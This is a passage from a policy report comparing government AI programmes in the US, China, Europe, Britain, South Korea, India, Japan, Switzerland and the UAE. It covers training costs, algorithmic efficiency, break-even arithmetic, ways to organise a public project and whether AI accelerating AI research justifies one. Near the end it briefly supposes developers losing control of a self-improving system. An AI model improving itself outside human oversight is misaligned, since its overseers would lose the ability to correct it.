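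Gil does not intend to use it that way. He said in December that the laboratories would adapt existing models with their own data and expertise rather than build leading ones, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. To keep costs down, he expects the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers to get about three-quarters of their tokens from open models. The private company Reflection AI will supply some of these, as Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May. The department is also developing an open-weight model for science, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, a small American company. The first outside contributors had until late August 2026 to deliver scientific data for it, the Department of Energy (2026) says on the project's website.

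The government sets the aims of Genesis, but private companies build the models and take the risk of choosing the wrong technical approach, so it is not a public frontier AI project. This is close to the arrangement that follows from Naughton's doubts about officials' foresight. Genesis also puts public money into specialised scientific tools, which companies have less reason to build.

One year is too short to judge Genesis. Ian Buck of Nvidia says that a project at Argonne National Laboratory has cut some materials simulations from weeks to days, but Nvidia is a partner in the project and sells the chips. Two goals for 2028 will be easy to check. The SPARC fusion reactor, which a Genesis project is helping to model, should produce more energy than it uses, and the Department of Energy wants a scientifically useful quantum computer that can correct its own errors.

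The mission's overall goal will be much harder to check. The Department of Energy wants to double the productivity and impact of American scientists and engineers in ten years, while the White House says the aim is to double the country's research output. A government could double output by hiring twice as many scientists, without changing their productivity. Productivity would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year to double in ten years, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

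### Public AI projects in other countries

Most other governments have less money and different aims. Many speak of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can control itself, but they use the term for everything from a data centre to a national language model. The details below on programmes outside China and the United States date from 2025 and early 2026, and several of those programmes had major decisions due later in 2026.

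| Programme | Main aim | Money | Computing power | Output | Result against its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI and venture funds | A leading AI industry | 60 billion and 100 billion yuan | 2,185 exaflops nationwide, public and private | Stakes in young companies | Strong industry, but the funds are too new to judge |
| US Genesis Mission | Science | Over $5 billion, not all of it new | Over 4,000 exaflops at low precision, shared with other work | 297 projects | Too early |
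| EU gigafactories | Frontier training in Europe | €20 billion planned | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | None yet | Too early, and behind schedule |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit and Isambard-AI | British research and companies | Up to £500 million, plus £225 million for the computer | 5,448 chips | A working public supercomputer | Computer delivered, unit too early |
| South Korea's model competition | Close to the frontier | About 530 billion won | Chips rented or supplied for the teams | Several large Korean models | Too early |
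| Japan's planned national developer | Industry and robots | About 1 trillion yen over five years | Not settled | None yet | Too early |
| IndiaAI Mission | Local needs | About 104 billion rupees | Over 38,000 chips | Models for Indian languages | Partly met |
| Switzerland's Apertus | An open model in many languages | Part of public research budgets | Over 10,000 chips in a shared machine | Two models | Met |
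| UAE's Falcon | The best open model | Undisclosed | Up to 4,096 chips | Falcon 180B | Met briefly |

The European Commission has the most ambitious plan for computing power. In February 2025 it promised €20 billion, with private partners, for up to five "AI gigafactories" big enough to train frontier models. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries, but the formal call for bids slipped from 2025 into 2026. Europe's existing public machines are far smaller. The largest, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. It has less than a third of the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger, and it serves every branch of science.

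The Commission has been slower to pay for models. In October 2025 it announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring European developers together, but the main public language-model project at that point, OpenEuroLLM, had a budget of €37.4 million. Anthropic spent more than a hundred times as much on computing that year. About twenty universities, companies and computing centres share the OpenEuroLLM money to build open models that cover all the EU's official languages. That is a sensible goal for the budget, but it does not make the project a European frontier programme, and it would be unfair to call it a failure for not matching OpenAI.

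Britain chose to support companies and researchers instead of commissioning a national model. In 2025 the government allotted up to £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit, and in July it opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI was built within two years and has users, so that part of the plan worked. Its 5,448 chips give it about 7 per cent of Horinger's computing power. That is plenty for academic AI research but too little to train a model that competes with the best.

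Apertus is an example of a small country achieving a modest aim in AI. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and published the data sources and training methods along with the model. Commercial developers rarely do this, because their methods are valuable and their data may expose them to lawsuits. Apertus performed well below the leading commercial models when it came out, but its makers succeeded in building a model that others could inspect and that handled languages such as Swiss German and Romansh.

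South Korea's programme is the closest to a public frontier AI project and the most interesting test of Naughton's idea of a tournament. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, and gave them chips, data and money for staff. The teams had to build models from scratch that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models. The ministry planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained.

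In January 2026 the ministry dropped two of the teams, NC AI and Naver. Naver, one of the country's biggest internet companies, had reused an image-processing component of Alibaba's Qwen model. The decision was encouraging, because Chinese mayors have found it very hard to let a well-connected company lose. The ministry then weakened the effect a little by reopening the competition to let in a new team. The 95 per cent target also makes this a programme for catching up, and a demanding one. The leading models keep improving, so a team that reached the target in January could miss it in July.

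The rule against foreign components also adds time and expense, because developers can't reuse free ones. It makes sense if Korea wants engineers who understand every part of a model, or fears losing access to Chinese components. It is harder to justify if the only aim is to give Korean companies good AI.

India's government has put more emphasis on access. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, has a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years. By late 2025 it had secured more than 38,000 chips, which start-ups and researchers can rent at a discount. It also lent 4,096 Nvidia chips to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models that it had trained from scratch for Indian languages, the larger with 105 billion parameters. The mission has therefore delivered the chips and models it promised. A better test of the money's value is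 whether Indians prefer Sarvam's models to ChatGPT, which also works in Hindi, but there is not yet enough evidence to tell.

Since 2024 a Japanese scheme called GENIAC has paid part of the computing costs of many developers, which avoids the Fifth Generation project's mistake of backing one design. But in December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years on a single new company, with SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks among its partners. The company would build a very large model for use in Japanese industry and robots. Japan is strong in robotics, so the choice of field is reasonable. Spending so much on one company is harder to defend unless the contract lets the government stop paying if the work goes badly.

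The United Arab Emirates got close to the frontier of open models sooner than any of these countries. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023 after training it on up to 4,096 chips. It ranked first among open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but American, French and Chinese developers overtook it within months. The institute has since concentrated more on small models and on Arabic, where it has fewer competitors. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain has also built its ALLaM model around Arabic.

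A university in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, from one of Alibaba's open models. This was a cheap way to get a good result, but Naver lost its place in Korea by taking the same shortcut. A rich government might take it because models go out of date quickly. An airliner or a power line is useful for decades, but the Emirates' Falcon 180B was out of date within a year, and the country would have had to pay for a better model every year to keep its place.

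## How far the argument carries over to frontier AI

China did best in industries that many firms could afford to enter, such as electric cars, and worst where a few foreign companies held the know-how, as in advanced chips. Frontier AI resembles each of these in some respects.

| Feature | Electric cars and batteries | Airliners and advanced chips | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Low enough for dozens of start-ups | Billions before the first sale | Moderate for one training run, many billions a year to keep up |
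| Serious developers | Hundreds at first, then far fewer | Two or three for each product | Perhaps five to ten |
| Spread of methods | Fast, through suppliers and engineers who change jobs | Slow, because much of the skill is tacit or secret | Basic methods are public, the newest are secret |
| Scarce inputs | Few | Foreign machines, engines and experienced engineers | Advanced chips and experienced researchers |
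| Time before the product is outdated | Several years | Decades for an airliner, a few years for a chip | Often less than a year |

### What it costs to enter and to keep up

Training a single good model costs less than one might expect from the industry's budgets. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

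An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Huawei's site at Horinger could in theory finish the run in five weeks, Europe's JUPITER in four months and Britain's Isambard-AI in a year and a half, if each were used for nothing else.

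Kaplan's figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. But it applies only to "most" models, and a commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

Keeping up is much more expensive, because a developer has to run many experiments to work out how to train its next model. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That would pay for more than sixty training runs of 10²⁶ operations, although some of it went on serving customers, who brought in $16.286 billion. The company plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), while Mowshowitz's *Anthropic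 Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion.

A government that budgets only for the final training run would get one model but no means of developing the next. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Developers, methods and chips

The leading developers have similarly capable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into one scale of capability. The ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 points of each other. The best score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so that gap equalled about four months of progress. Customers benefit from such close competition, but an official who has to pick a winner will find it hard because test results hardly distinguish the candidates.

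A newcomer with enough money could probably still find computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total is probably still below half with the laboratories inside Google and Meta included, but the leaders' share may grow a lot within a few years. Demand for running models also appears to be rising much faster than supply.

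Methods spread only partly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these make a 44-fold gain in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

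Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the whole field is sixfold a year. Patel and Han's models were tiny and went through only the first stage of training, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest may come from methods that companies keep secret. Companies take this secrecy seriously. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

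Chips are the hardest input for many countries to secure. Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Experienced researchers are scarce too. AI can now do some of their work, but a newcomer cannot buy the best AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, and its best public model scored 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's figures.

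Most governments that start a frontier project now would therefore be catching up. Naughton's premise that there is nobody to copy applies to a handful of companies, and would apply to a government only if it took over one of them or overtook them all. A latecomer in AI can copy the leaders only in part, and the leaders keep advancing.

### How quickly a model loses its value

If the computing power needed for a given level of capability keeps falling sixfold a year, then over three years it falls by a factor of

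6 × 6 × 6 = 216

Suppose a government sets out in 2026 to match that year's best model and succeeds in 2029. If the original took 10²⁶ operations, a developer using 2029 methods could match it with about 5 × 10²³. That would cost roughly $650,000 at the prices above, which a university department could afford.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger computers, Ho and colleagues needed to know how much a model improves when only its computing power increases. They had suitable data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, which imply gains of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year. Over three years, those rates compound to gains of 64, 125 and 8,000 times. The full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

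Small developers may also miss some of the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a method improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. The university department might therefore need more than $650,000. But it could also train its model partly on the output of a better one, an option that Ho and colleagues deliberately left out of their estimate.

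Progress may have sped up since then. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. Scores on capability tests have not accelerated nearly as much, so multiplying the sixfold figure by seven would be wrong.

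A project that owns general-purpose computers and is free to change its plans loses much less. If it trains a new model in 2029 with that year's methods, each computing operation will achieve as much as 216 operations did in 2026. Better methods therefore make the computers more useful, even as they make a finished model nearly worthless. The project gains from this only if its staff can learn the new methods and its rules allow them to drop the old ones, which the Fifth Generation's ten-year plan made difficult.

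AI data centres also fall behind quickly. The capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, a site that opens as the world's largest will have about 3 per cent of the new leader's capacity three years later. Its owner could still do useful research there but could not lead without buying more chips.

Governments can avoid paying for an outdated model by defining the target relative to the frontier, as South Korea did, but then nobody can say in advance how much meeting it will cost.

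### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government is considering a project that costs $20 billion. Taxes discourage some work and investment, and suppose this adds 30 per cent to the cost, bringing it to $26 billion. Success would be worth $200 billion to the country. With no spillovers, the project must raise the chance of success by at least

(20 × 1.3) ÷ 200 = 0.13

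or 13 percentage points. That is an increase over what would have happened anyway. If private companies already had a 90 per cent chance of producing the same benefit, the project could add at most 10 points, and it would lose money however well its managers ran it.

| Change to the example | Increase in the chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 13 points |
| Spillovers add another $200 billion to the value of success | 6.5 points |
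| The government later gets $8 billion back by selling its computers | 7.8 points |
| Foreign retaliation costs $10 billion | 18 points |
| The project's cost triples | 39 points |
| Success only brings forward by one year a benefit worth $20 billion a year | 130 points, which is impossible |

The last row is the most relevant to the United States, where private developers would probably build similar models soon after a public project did. In a country with no leading developer, a public project could raise the chance of having a domestic frontier model from almost zero, but the model would be worth less than $200 billion if companies there could rent a foreign one of the same quality.

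The tripled cost is realistic, as Concorde showed. An early review is the cheapest protection. Suppose the government first commits $5 billion to each project, then cancels half of them, all of which would have failed. Average spending falls to $12.5 billion, and the project needs to add only about 8 points. Real reviewers would make some mistakes, so the saving would be smaller.

### Six ways to organise a project

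People who favour a state laboratory mostly cite security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) says that no AI company in 2024 had good enough protection to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone foreign intelligence services. Aschenbrenner's claim that competition would keep companies from pausing looks too strong now, because on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. But six weeks is short, and Mowshowitz takes the company's stock market filing to mean that it would not slow down much unless its rivals did too.

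Chessen and Martell object that a secret laboratory would make the public distrust AI. They compare AI with nuclear power, which has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but was held back by its association with the bomb. High building costs also held it back, so the comparison is loose. Bostrom makes a better point about oversight. Even as vice president, Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he learned of it only when he became president. Bostrom also notes that no government is publicly known to run a frontier AI effort. This means nobody can say whether a state laboratory could keep up.

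Backing one firm would leave the engineering to people who already do it well. In one of Bostrom's versions, the government gives a single company subsidies and tax breaks, hinders its competitors and lets it buy them. That company could hold back a product it thought harmful without a rival soon selling the same thing. With several companies, more of the profit would go to users through lower prices. Bostrom does not say which he prefers.

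The difficulty is choosing which firm to back. When the leading developers are a few months apart, picking one is close to guessing, and Naughton found that China repeatedly failed to create national champions in chips. If a government lets the firm it chose buy up the competitors, it also can't compare them to see whether it chose badly.

Funding several rivals avoids that mistake and fits the history of Chinese electric cars. It would also let a government support technical approaches that commercial developers neglect, as Chessen and Martell recommend. But splitting the computing power for experiments slows everyone down. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, due to Ryan Greenblatt, in which

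progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If five teams of the same size share a supply of chips equally, each has a fifth of the computing power and advances at 0.2^0.45, or about 48 per cent, of the speed of one such team with all the chips. That slowdown is reasonable if the teams are trying different things and nobody knows which will work, but it is a lot to accept if they are all trying the same thing. Starting with several teams and later giving the losers' chips to the winners would limit the slowdown.

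A government that provides shared computing power does not have to choose a method or a company, and its machines remain useful when methods change. The AI Now Institute objected that the money tends to flow back to the same large technology companies. A more practical problem is that public machines usually serve many groups at once. If a hundred groups shared JUPITER equally, each would need 33 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Shared computing therefore suits academic research better than frontier training, unless the operator gives one team most of the machine for months while the others wait.

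If the state paid only for results, private investors would carry the risk, but the state would need a good test of those results. Kaplan's objections to using pretraining loss as a speed limit show how hard such a test is to find. A prize for low loss would have favoured OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, over its o3 model, with 0.902. But o3 was the more capable model, scoring 149 on Anthropic's capability index to GPT-4.5's 137, because it had learned more in the later stages of training.

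Kaplan thinks a broad capability index would work better as a limit, partly because a company that makes its model look weak will lose customers. That safeguard does not help with a prize, because the developer gains by making the model look strong, for example by training it on questions like those in the tests. A buyer could keep the tests secret or pay for a particular job, such as translating court documents with fewer than a set number of errors. Either would be easier to do for a specialised tool than for a general model.

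Belfield argues for an international consortium, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It would begin with a pilot and spend more only if the pilot went well. Belfield expects it to be more legitimate, more secure and less hostile to other countries than a project run by one state or one company, and expects countries to join to get advanced chips. Sharing the cost would also suit small countries.

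Speed is the main objection. Bostrom writes that many international organisations are slow and may be incapable of running a competitive project. Belfield accepts that building the institutions needed could take decades. At a sixfold efficiency gain a year, the computing needed for the original target would fall by a factor of almost 8,000 during five years of negotiation.

Belfield also assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing, perhaps to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would put them out of reach for almost any company. That is 2,000 times the figure Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models. Belfield said that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for sharing costs, and they have, at least for a single giant run. The case for sharing the cost of years of experiments is still strong, because those budgets have grown as much as anyone expected.

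Of these designs, shared computing power and a competition with early eliminations lose the least when officials guess wrong. A government needs a special reason to bet on a single laboratory or company. The most serious reason people give is that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that a small lead becomes decisive.

### If AI speeds up AI research

In most industries, a six-month lead is worth about six months of extra sales, plus whatever the leader learns from making those sales. The reply to Naughton is that a lead in AI could be worth far more, because the leader can use its best model to build a better one.

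There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fall to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent ordinary work.

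In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Capability depends on algorithms and computing power, so if computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If faster progress speeds up further progress, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

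Tadepalli disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. This matters to a government because a rich latecomer could buy some of the same speed if computing power caused much of the acceleration. If the best models caused it, the companies that own them have an advantage that money cannot easily buy.

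In an invented example, company A is six months ahead of company B, and any company that reaches A's present level can work twice as fast from then on. Over the next six months, A makes twelve months' worth of ordinary progress and B makes six, so the gap between their models doubles from six months' worth of progress to twelve. But B has now reached the level where it can double its speed too, and it is still only six months behind by the calendar. Faster research makes the lead larger without making it last longer. The lead's value then depends on what A can do in those six months that B cannot undo later, which Aschenbrenner thought could include winning a war.

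If that is right, almost any project would break even. Suppose success is worth $20 trillion instead of $200 billion. The $20 billion project then needs to raise the chance of success by only 0.13 percentage points. But if hurrying also raised the chance of an equally large loss by 0.13 points, for instance because developers lost control of a system, that would cancel the gain. Kaplan writes that, because alignment is so uncertain, AI must not improve itself without human oversight. At these stakes the cost to taxpayers hardly matters and Naughton's point about China's income level has little force, so the decision depends on whether a public project would make a good outcome more likely.

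The argument also favours whoever is already ahead. A new state laboratory would start behind, and its models would fall further behind as the leaders accelerated. A government persuaded by this reply would have to take over or work with an existing leader, and few countries have one. Even in those countries, public money might not speed up progress much. Mowshowitz describes getting AI to improve itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and by late October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. A government could add protection against theft and the power to make every developer slow down at once, which no company can buy.
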